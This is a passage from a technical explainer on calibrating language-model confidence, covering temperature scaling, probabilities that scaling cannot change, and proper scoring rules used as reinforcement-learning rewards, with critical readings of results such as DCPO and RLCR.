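A single temperature can therefore remove most of a very large ECE. However, Luo and colleagues chose, without labels, the temperature that brought each model's probabilities closest to those of its own base model, rather than fitting it by log loss on correct answers. Their result depends on the base model being well calibrated.

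When a model and its base model give different options the highest probability, matching the two can make the temperature far too high. An earlier method therefore excluded all such questions. Luo and colleagues kept them but gave them less weight, which lowered the average ECE over the 12 models from 6.7% to 5.1%.

A temperature fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. *XDecideBench* (2026) fits one temperature on English examples and applies it in other languages. On MASSIVE, a set of short user requests classified by intent, this lowered the ECE of Qwen3.8-27B from 13–20%, depending on the language, to 3–9%. The ECE of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 12–25% to roughly 3–9%.

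Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, are more pessimistic about transfer between subjects. They propose fine-tuning the model to increase the entropy of its predictions while keeping its training log loss low, and report particular advantages on unfamiliar subjects. Entropy is not a proper score, since it is highest for a uniform guess whatever the right answers are, so the method needs the log loss constraint to stop the increase in entropy at about the right point.

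How much a temperature helps also varies between models. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescales the logits for "yes" and "no" in questions about whether one thing directly causes another. A higher temperature lowered both the ECE and the Brier score of Gemma-31B, but made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which had a lower ECE before rescaling.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a richer correction, matrix scaling with a penalty, to a model trained to be sycophantic. The correction was fitted on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It lowered the model's ECE from 10.7% to 4.2%, compared with 3.7% for a neutrally fine-tuned model after the same correction. The paper treats the difference as damage that matrix scaling can't repair. But a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy could have an ECE of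 about 4% by chance alone on 800 test questions with ten bins, so a half-point difference is weak evidence of such damage.

### When no temperature can help

Some systems return probabilities that no temperature can change. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Jev rounds to two decimals, and in about three quarters of its answers one option gets exactly 1.00 and the others get 0. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

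On 1,000 Portuguese requests, 728 answers had a probability of 1.00, and 724 of these were right. The rounding did little harm to calibration, and the overall ECE was 2.0%. But the four wrong answers gave the true option a probability of zero, so the log loss is infinite at every temperature and can't be used to choose one. If many more of the 728 answers had been wrong, the engineer would have needed a different kind of correction. Histogram binning, for example, would replace 1.00 with the accuracy observed at that value, which was 99.5% here.

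The same problem occurs with confidences estimated from samples. If all 50 sampled answers have the same meaning, the estimated confidence is 100%, and no temperature applied to that number will lower it. Sampling again at a higher token temperature might lower it, but could also change the most common answer.

### Proper scores as rewards for stated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence correctly. Suppose that its answer is right with probability $p$ and that it writes the confidence $q$. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward is the negative Brier score, $-(q-y)^2$, its expected value is

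$$-(q-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

As with the rain forecast, the best confidence to report is $q=p$, the true chance of being correct. This holds for any strictly proper score.

The model also chooses its answer, which determines $p$. If a right answer earns an additional point, the expected total is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

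Log loss doesn't have this property when the two rewards have these weights. If the best available answer has a 20% chance of being right, giving it with 20% confidence yields an average reward of $0.20-0.50=-0.30$, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence yields 0. Strict properness therefore ensures the right confidence for a given answer without ensuring that the model gives its best answer.

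*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared such rewards on Qwen3-8B using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and favours those with above-average rewards. When only correctness earned a reward, average confidence on 30 competition problems (AIME 2024) rose from about 88% to over 98%, although only about 40% of the answers were right. Applying a temperature to such a confidence, treated as a forecast of "right" or "wrong", could lower it only to 50%, which is still above the share of right answers.

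RLCR, a method from 2025, adds a Brier penalty to the reward for correctness. Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, splits the output in two. The reward for correctness affects only the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward affects only the tokens of the stated confidence. These are averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with ECE measured on the stated confidence:

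| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 46.4% | 43.5% |
| GRPO, reward for correctness only | 57.4% | 37.2% |
| RLCR, Brier penalty added | 56.5% | 13.9% |
| DCPO, separate rewards | 60.8% | 12.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that combining the two rewards improves calibration but lowers accuracy. Their evidence for this is weak on mathematics, where RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five sets and less accurate on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. The drop in accuracy was clearer on programming tasks, where the average was 51.4% with GRPO and 48.2% with RLCR, while ECE fell from 28.7% to 18.6%. DCPO reached 51.5% accuracy on those tasks with an ECE of 17.5%.

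They attribute the trade-off to conflicting gradients. If right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, making right answers more likely also raises average confidence, but an overconfident model needs lower confidence. However, their derivation assumes that accuracy, which average confidence should match, stays fixed. If right answers have 95% confidence and wrong ones 85%, raising accuracy from 40% to 50% raises average confidence only from 89% to 90%. The model's overconfidence therefore shrinks from 49 to 40 points in this example, so the conflict can't fully explain the trade-off.

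An experiment gives better support for separating the rewards. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 25.8%.

Properness explains little of DCPO's success, because its confidence reward isn't a proper score. The reward is the negative absolute error between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among all samples for that question. Suppose the chance of being right is 70%, the two parts have equal weight, and the number of samples is large. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median target, 0.85, so the best response would overstate the confidence by 15 points. In practice, the mixture had a lower ECE than either part alone (13.8% with only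 the answer's own result and 20.9% with only the share).

Proper rewards don't guarantee calibration on new tasks either. Laya, an open model with the same kind of interface as Jev, was trained partly on rewards built from strictly proper scores, according to Brom's reading of its code. One version still had an ECE of 23.2% on English requests from MASSIVE, because it was underconfident. A temperature of 0.40, fitted by minimizing log loss on 1,000 labelled requests, reduced the ECE to 2.2%.
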